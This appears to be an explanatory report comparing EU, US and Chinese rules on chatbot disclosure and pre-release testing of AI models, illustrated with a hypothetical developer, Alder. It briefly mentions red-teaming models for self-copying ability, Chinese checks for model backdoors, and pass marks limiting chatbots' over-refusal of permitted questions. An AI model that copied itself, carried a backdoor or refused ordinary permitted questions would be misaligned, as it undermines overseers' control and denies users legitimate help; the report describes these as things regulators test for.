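# Chatbot transparency under the EU AI Act, and where AI models must by law be tested before release

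## Which rules count as transparency duties and binding tests

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Some of its rules cover chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and others cover the trained networks, or models, that chatbots run on. Since August 2026, companies that offer a chatbot in the EU have had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them for large-scale risks and report to a regulator. The United States has no comparable federal rules. Congress has passed no general law requiring tests before release, the White House relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and California and some other states have passed narrower laws.

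The EU places binding duties on developers and the US federal government mostly does not, but people use "binding testing" for different arrangements. California can fine a large developer over its safety testing without telling it which tests to run. A developer that gives its model to US government specialists for a month undergoes real testing, but could have refused. A comparison of countries therefore has to cover both what each rule requires of the company and what happens if the company doesn't comply.

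### Who is who in a chatbot launch

Suppose a company called Alder trains a network called Alder-1 and on the same day opens a chatbot that uses it, Alder Chat, to the public in Paris and San Francisco. The trained network is the model, and the chatbot, the product that people use, is the system. Some duties apply to the model and others to the system. A duty to tell users that they are talking to AI has to apply to Alder Chat, because that is what they talk to. A duty to check whether the network could help someone build a weapon makes more sense for Alder-1, because hundreds of other companies may build it into their products.

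The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Alder is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A bank whose staff draft letters with Alder Chat is therefore a deployer, but a student who uses it to practise French verbs at home is not.

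A company that builds on somebody else's model can be a provider rather than just a deployer. If a travel agency licenses Alder-1 and launches its own branded booking assistant, the agency is the provider of that assistant, or a "downstream provider" in the Act's terms. "Deploy" has a different meaning in California's main law on advanced models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53. There, it means to make a model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. Alder therefore deploys Alder-1 on launch day under SB 53, while the bank is the deployer under the EU Act. This report uses "deployer" in the European sense from here on.

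Several laws single out the most capable models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). If Alder-1 has one trillion parameters and Alder trained it on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute is about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs.

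That would make Alder-1 a "frontier model" under SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward), so a model can pass the threshold after its first training run. For example, a first run of 9 × 10^25 operations and further training of 2 × 10^25 add up to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

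Alder can calculate compute before training starts, but compute is only a proxy for what the model can do, and the threshold becomes outdated, so SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark measures the ability that causes concern more directly than compute does, but because it is secret, Alder cannot work out by itself whether its model is covered.

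### Three kinds of transparency

"Transparency" covers telling people that they are talking to an AI, marking AI-generated content, and documenting a model for regulators, business customers or the public. Article 50 of the AI Act covers the first two. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, it requires Alder to design its chatbot so that people are explicitly informed when they interact with it directly. Alder must also put machine-readable marks on generated content so that software can detect it.

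Notice and marking protect different people. Someone who asks Alder Chat for a picture knows where it came from, but a friend who later receives the picture has never seen the chatbot or its notice, so only a mark or label can help that friend. For the same reason, Article 50 puts separate duties on deployers. A business that publishes a deepfake (AI-made or altered image, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic) must disclose that AI made or altered it. A business must also disclose when it publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control.

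General-purpose models "were not part of the regulation's initial draft", according to a scholarly note, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, and the rules for them form a separate part of the Act. Annex XI covers the technical documentation that a model's provider must draw up, and Annex XII covers the information the provider must give to companies that build the model into their own systems, according to a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024). The travel agency, but not its customers, would be entitled to the Annex XII material about Alder-1.

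SB 53 belongs entirely under documentation, although its official title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires Alder to publish a report about Alder-1 when releasing the model, but it doesn't require Alder Chat to identify itself as a machine. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about California passing an "AI transparency law" whether chatbot users will notice any difference.

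### Five kinds of testing rule

Pre-release testing means evaluating a model or system for dangerous or unlawful behaviour before making it available. Rules on such testing fall into five kinds, and a single law may combine several.

1. *Publishing one's own safety practice.* Alder must post a document that explains how it tests its models and what it does about the results. The law fixes the topics and Alder writes the content.
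2. *A duty to test.* Alder must carry out evaluations of Alder-1, whether or not anyone outside the company ever sees the results.
3. *A duty to report results.* Alder must send its findings, or a summary of them, to an authority.
4. *Testing by an outside or government evaluator.* Someone other than Alder examines Alder-1: a hired auditor, an accredited laboratory or a state body.
5. *Approval before release.* Alder may not open the chatbot to the public until an authority has accepted it.

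SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their own practices. A committee analysis for the California Assembly described it as "a very light-touch approach". As a large frontier developer, Alder must publish a framework that explains, among other subjects, how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to check its work. The statute prescribes no particular test and sets no passing mark. Alder's report on a new model must summarise the risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but Alder could apparently comply by reporting that none did. It may publish the report "concurrently with" the release, so the public may not see the results before the model is available.

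The same statute requires Alder to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Alder must also report certain serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but a company can meet that duty without having tested anything.

Voluntary practice in the United States goes furthest in outside testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The Center for AI Standards and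 Innovation (CAISI) does this work. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) notes that the office was recently renamed and is now abbreviated CAISSI. Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary window of up to 30 days in which the government can examine a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. In December 2026, six firms agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

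Under EU product law, a company needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell some high-risk AI, such as software inside certain medical devices. A notified body is an officially designated organisation that tests, inspects and certifies. In these cases, outside testing works almost like approval. A general chatbot such as Alder Chat does not normally need a certificate.

Approval before release also differs from a power to block. Under an approval rule, Alder cannot launch its chatbot until the government approves it. Under a blocking power, Alder may launch unless the government intervenes, so the government has to notice the problem and act in time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have been working on a draft bill that would create a blocking power and override state AI laws. The bill remains a proposal.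 Executive Order 14409 expressly declines to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### What gives a rule its force

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all member states without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the Act, and only another regulation can change it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, has amended it once, postponing some of its deadlines. Until such an amendment takes effect, neither the Commission nor a company can treat a deadline as moved.

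A US federal statute has comparable force across the country and can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. A state statute binds companies within the state's reach unless Congress overrides it. SB 53 does not apply, by its own terms, to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's statement on signing the bill, in which he defended state action "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

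A president uses executive orders to instruct federal agencies, and they can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. President Biden's order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 without needing a vote in Congress, and a president could rescind Executive Order 14409 the same way. Executive Order 14409 also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a citizen cannot sue an agency for failing to set up the testing scheme.

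The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 explain how it interprets the law. They create no new duties, and the courts have the final say on what the Article means. But the Commission also enforces the rules, so ignoring its guidelines is usually unwise for a company.

Codes of practice and technical standards each offer one recognised way of meeting a binding duty. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the code on AI-generated content as "an adequate, voluntary means" of demonstrating compliance. If Alder declines to follow the code, it must still mark its content and show that its own method is equally adequate. No code covers the chatbot notice, so there Alder chooses its own measures and takes the guidelines into account. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's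 request, go a little further because a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The last category is voluntary accords. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023, whose aims included ensuring that products are safe before public release. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a new "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Those commitments are public, but *Washington is keeping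 its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework the administration agreed with leading developers in August 2026 is not. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies comply with it.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can become legally binding, for example through a contract. If Alder promises a hospital in writing that outside experts will test every version of Alder-1, and the hospital pays for the service partly on that basis, the hospital can sue when Alder skips a test. A commitment signed at the White House is probably not a contract, because an American contract generally requires an exchange and the government gives nothing in return. Even an enforceable contract protects only its parties, and the hospital may prefer a discount to a lawsuit. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues for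 legislation and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) over the "dubious enforceability of contract terms", but it concerns the terms that AI companies impose on their users, so its argument applies only partly here. A contract can also limit a legal duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

Consumer-deception law is a second route. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. If Alder advertises that independent experts test every release, and they don't, the advertisement may be unlawful. The offence would be the false claim rather than the missing test, so a company that makes no claims about testing doesn't run this risk. WilmerHale therefore advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that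 these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. SB 53 has a narrower rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The most direct route is a statute that penalises a company for breaking its own published policy. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 made the practice mandatory. If Alder promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release and then omits it, only the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

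Alder also still writes the policy itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises voluntary commitments because companies revise them unilaterally and competition pushes companies to weaken them. Under SB 53, Alder can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is also harder to breach than a precise one, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

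California's SB 53 can make federal guidance binding even when the guidance has no legal force of its own. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose standards for reporting serious incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. After that, failing to meet the federal standards violates California law until the developer withdraws the declaration or the state ends the designation.

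## Early disclosure rules and voluntary promises, 2018 to 2024

California's governor signed SB 1001, a disclosure law for bots, on 28 September 2018, seven years before SB 53. It took effect on 1 July 2019. According to Steptoe's *No Bots About It*, legislators drafted it partly to prevent election interference, such as Twitter bots posting fake news. The law also covered companies that used bots to sell things to customers.

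The March 2018 version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), would have prohibited anyone from using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in California online, apparently for any purpose. It would also have required online platforms to let users report such bots, to respond quickly and to send the state's attorney general regular reports. The final law dropped the platform duties and covers only certain kinds of deception.

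Under the final text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018), a bot is an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Using one is unlawful only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law also defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but the prohibition doesn't use that term, so it also covers bots on smaller sites.

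Few chatbots meet all of these conditions. Alder advertises Alder Chat as an AI, so it has no intent to mislead people about whether they are talking to a human. A companion chatbot that pretends to be human to comfort a lonely user isn't selling anything or seeking a vote. Even a shop's chatbot that poses as a human employee called "Emma" may fall outside the law if everything it tells customers about the goods is true, because the shop then deceives them about Emma's identity but arguably not about the content of what it says. The law applies much more clearly to a bot that poses as a customer and praises a worthless product.

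Enforcement is also narrow. Perkins Coie (2019) noted that SB 1001 gives individuals no right to sue, although the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law. AB 410, a bill to amend SB 1001, stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### The EU chatbot duty, from Article 52 to Article 50

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the proposal that became the AI Act, took a different approach. Its Article 52 would have required providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The duty would have applied whether the system sold shoes or helped with homework, and a regulator would not have had to prove intent to deceive. Emma's provider would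 have had to build in a notice unless the circumstances already made it obvious that Emma was a machine. The proposal exempted systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime, but not those that the public can use to report a crime.

Article 52 also required businesses to tell people when they used emotion recognition on them and to disclose deepfakes. It did not cover AI-written articles or require machine-readable marks on generated content.

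The chatbot duty changed little over the next three years. The provisional agreement of December 2023, as reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52*, limited the duty to systems that interact with people "directly". It also specified that the machine's nature must be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", whereas the 2021 wording had left open to whom it must be obvious. The final Act kept both changes and renumbered the provision, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* shows. The duty began to apply in August 2026.

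### Why legislators added rules for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal therefore covered ChatGPT as a chatbot more than a year before ChatGPT existed, but it had no rules aimed at the underlying model. Its heavier duties depended largely on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider specifies in instructions, marketing and technical documents. A tool sold for ranking job applicants would have counted as high-risk, but a model that can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry has no single intended purpose.

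*General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing for the European Parliament, reported scientists' warnings that this created a loophole. The Act would regulate particular uses of a "foundation model", then the common name for a large, adaptable model, but not the model itself. If a recruitment firm built its ranking tool on Alder-1, the firm would carry the legal duties, although only Alder would know how it had trained the model.

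ChatGPT was only partly responsible for closing this loophole, although many accounts give it the credit. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), for example, describes European policymakers as having been "caught off-guard" by its release, but member states were already debating how to treat general-purpose systems, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* pointed out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its negotiating position six days later, so it can hardly have written the provisions on general-purpose AI in response. But the Council had put off the hard question of how to regulate it. According to its press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI built into high-risk systems, but only after a later implementing act (a secondary rule) had specified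 how.

ChatGPT made that delay much harder to defend. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, said that any remaining doubts about the need for rules quickly vanished, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Europe's first AI rules*.

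The Parliament took a few months to decide what the rules should look like. Its lead negotiators first proposed adding systems that generate complex texts without human oversight to the high-risk list, according to Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence*. That would have put chatbots, even when used for trivial tasks, in the same class as software that screens job applicants. By March 2023, Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei had presented a plan for separate obligations on general-purpose AI, as Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union’s plans to regulate artificial intelligence* reported.

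The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's legislative record. Its text defined a foundation model as one trained "on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* explains that a new Article 28b placed duties on the providers of such models but not on their users. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the aim was to cover the whole chain from model to product, with developers looking for risks, testing and documenting early on, whatever the model's eventual use.

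On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed the Parliament's approach, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, and the Council favoured "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Parliament and the Council compromised on two tiers of rules. All foundation models would have to meet transparency duties before reaching the market, and "high impact" models that might pose systemic risks would face a stricter regime, according to eucrim's *AI Act*. Negotiators reached the deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

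The final text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. The duties for developers of these models did not apply until August 2025, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The US government could act faster because it asked companies for promises instead of passing a law. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined later that year.

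The first of the eight commitments covers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, drawing on independent experts. The testers were to examine, among other things, whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, whether it helps find and exploit software flaws, and whether it can copy itself. Most of the companies already red-teamed their models internally. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the new part was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

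That promise let the companies choose the outside experts and decide how long to give them, and it did not oblige them to delay a launch, whatever the test results. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations, but could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. There is a good reason for that exception, since a detailed list of the weapons questions a model answers well would help people with harmful aims, but it also lets each company decide how much of the evidence outsiders see.

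The scope was also narrow. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) also noted. The examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 would have fallen outside the testing promise. It is also unclear whether the frontier stays fixed at July 2023 or moves with each release. If it moves, a company in second place could keep releasing increasingly dangerous models without the promise applying to them.

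The companies agreed to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images. The commitment did not cover text, and it expressly excluded the default voices of AI assistants. The companies also did not promise that their chatbots would identify themselves as AI.

The document sets no penalty for breaking a commitment. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the document did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House presented the promises as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The document does not make clear whether a foreign law such as the AI Act would count as such regulation.

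### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave the AI Act its final approval, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record. The 16 original signatories were more international than the White House group. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East and Zhipu.ai from China, as well as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

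The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. This promise on outside testing is weaker than the one made in Washington, because a signatory can decide that no external evaluation is appropriate.

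Unlike the White House text, the Seoul commitments provided for a bad enough test result to stop a release. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. But each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them.

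The Seoul text has no penalties either, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records it as a proposal by private companies rather than enacted law. There was already reason to doubt that promises alone would get testers access. Four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to open their systems to testing before deployment, but three had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

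### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, between the two sets of promises. Its power to bind private companies came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023).

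The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task was helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model with safeguards still counted, so Alder could not have avoided the definition by training Alder-1 to refuse dangerous requests.

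Because that definition is hard to apply before a model exists, the order also set interim thresholds based on training compute. The reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The second threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small model specialised in biology could be dangerous. Alder-1, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have exceeded the general threshold.

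Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines sat in a single data centre, were linked by fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a covered model, in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs are slower, but the government would still know about any single site that could produce a covered model within weeks.

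A developer's reports had to cover three subjects:

- its current and planned training of such models, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how the company secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Because of the word "planned", Alder would have had to tell the government about Alder-1 before there was anything to test, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments required.

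Section 4.2 of the order imposed reporting requirements on companies, but its wording doesn't support the common description of it as a testing mandate. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to send in the results of any relevant red-teaming "that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none would have had no results to send. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, nevertheless wrote that the section "imposes AI model testing and reporting requirements", and the law firm Linklaters used similar language.

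Section 4.2 of the order did not instruct developers to conduct red-team tests, though the wording that was to apply once NIST had issued its guidance offers a better argument for the common view. Companies would have to report each model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", which could be read as assuming that every model would undergo such tests. But this clause is only one item in a list of information to hand over, and the order described the purpose of the NIST guidelines as enabling developers to conduct the tests.

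The gap was probably smaller in practice than on paper. In July 2023 the leading developers had promised to red-team their most powerful new models, and the order required them to report the results of any testing they did. A large developer with nothing to report would have had to explain why to the government, at least informally. That pressure came from the voluntary promise and the binding reporting duty together, so a company that had made no such promise was under less of it.

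Section 4.2 did not require approval before release either. It set no passing mark or waiting period and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a launch. If Alder had found that Alder-1 could help a novice make a biological weapon, it would have had to report the result and any measures taken in response, but under this section it could still have released the model the next day.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile. It ended the instruction to collect reports on training runs, model weights, red-team results and large clusters, so companies no longer had to report this information under the order. It also removed the federal 10^26 threshold, although California later adopted the same number in SB 53. The companies'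 voluntary commitments did not depend on the order and so did not lapse with it, and the federal testing institute continued to work by agreement with developers.

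## China's assessment and filing before release, from 2023

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, about eleven weeks before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and they require more than the order did. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess the chatbot's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. In practice, the company usually can't launch the chatbot until the CAC is satisfied. The tests have fixed sample sizes and pass marks, but they mostly check for politically or legally forbidden content and barely cover the catastrophic risks that concern American and European lawmakers.

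### Which services have to file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's English text. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. If Alder opened Alder Chat to the public in Shanghai, they would apply even if its model were small, but they would not apply to a far more powerful model that Alder kept for its own researchers. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to report on risks from internal use.

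Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". These are roughly services that could influence what many people think or help them organise. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, reports that the requirement generally covers all typical chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, held interviews between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had direct experience of filings.

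Those lawyers described two filings. The older one, under 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, is largely a formality. Public generative services then go through a much harder one. The company submits a self-assessment report, its service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also creates test accounts so the provincial branch of the CAC can try the product before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies for this work, and they disagreed about whether provincial officials test the models themselves or just forward the papers to Beijing.

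An app that calls a model already on file only has to register with the local branch. For example, a Shanghai travel agency could register a booking assistant built on a filed Chinese model.

The Measures set no specific penalty for skipping the filing. Where other laws set no penalty either, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, the CAC can have other bodies take "technical measures", which presumably include blocking. Apps already online must display the name of the filed model they use and its filing or registration number, so an unfiled service is fairly easy to spot. *人工智能月刊* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a national campaign against abuses in AI applications had acted on more than 14,000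 products by July 2026. That figure covers all kinds of violations, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing.

### How a model passes or fails

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sets out how to carry out a security assessment, which the Measures don't explain. It released a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

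Neither document is law. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions notes that "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. But the 2024 document, TC260-003, told companies to assess themselves by its methods and submit the report when they filed, so ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* suggested that it might become binding in effect. The new standard also expressly supports the filing system.

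The company can run these tests itself or hire an agency. It starts with the training data, and has to reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to help find forbidden material. Then it writes three banks of test questions:

- at least 2,000 questions that could draw out forbidden content, covering 31 listed risks;
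- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse;
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, geography and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The third bank stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. A model that refused every question about China would fail, because at least 180 of the 500 questions in a bank of the minimum size concern the country. The 2025 standard sets these minimum samples and results:

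| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
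| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Suppose Alder tests Alder-1 with samples of the minimum size. In both the manual and the software check, 930 of 1,000 answers (93 per cent) are acceptable, so the model passes both. It also passes the test on questions it should refuse, refusing 288 of 300 (96 per cent). But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7 per cent), and the limit is 15 (5 per cent). The standard requires every result to be satisfactory, so Alder-1 fails the check on model output as a whole.

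Alder retrains the model to be less cautious. The new version refuses only 12 (4 per cent) of the questions it should answer, but only 282 (94 per cent) of those it should refuse. That is three short of the required 285, so it fails again, because the same version has to pass both tests.

Under TC260-003, a filing could still be accepted if the company failed an item in the assessment. The company had to explain the failure and, if its existing measures fell short, describe how it would meet the requirement later. The regulator then decided whether the explanation was good enough. In such cases, the assessment report's overall conclusion would be that the company had "partially" met the requirements. If the company ran the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report, which made it harder for them to blame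 junior staff for a misleading result.

The pass marks are also averages across all the risks. At the minimum sizes, only 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank and 20 of the 500 in the refusal bank need to cover terrorism and extremism. Random samples would include about 25 of those 50 and 12 of those 20. A model could handle every one of them badly, lose about 2.5 percentage points on the first test and 4 on the second, and still pass both if it did well on everything else. The company would presumably notice the problem, and the CAC might, but it wouldn't be visible from the percentages alone.

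The main pass marks did not change between 2024 and 2025, but the newer standard requires the question banks to cover every language and type of output that the service supports. A company can therefore no longer test a multilingual image generator only with Chinese text. The standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In a note to its translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given that Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

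### Political content and catastrophic risks

Eight of the 31 risks are types of content that violate "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity, harming the country's image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Another nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights. The other two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive services such as medical information.

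A company must write at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 for each of the others. The refusal bank needs to cover only those 17 risks.

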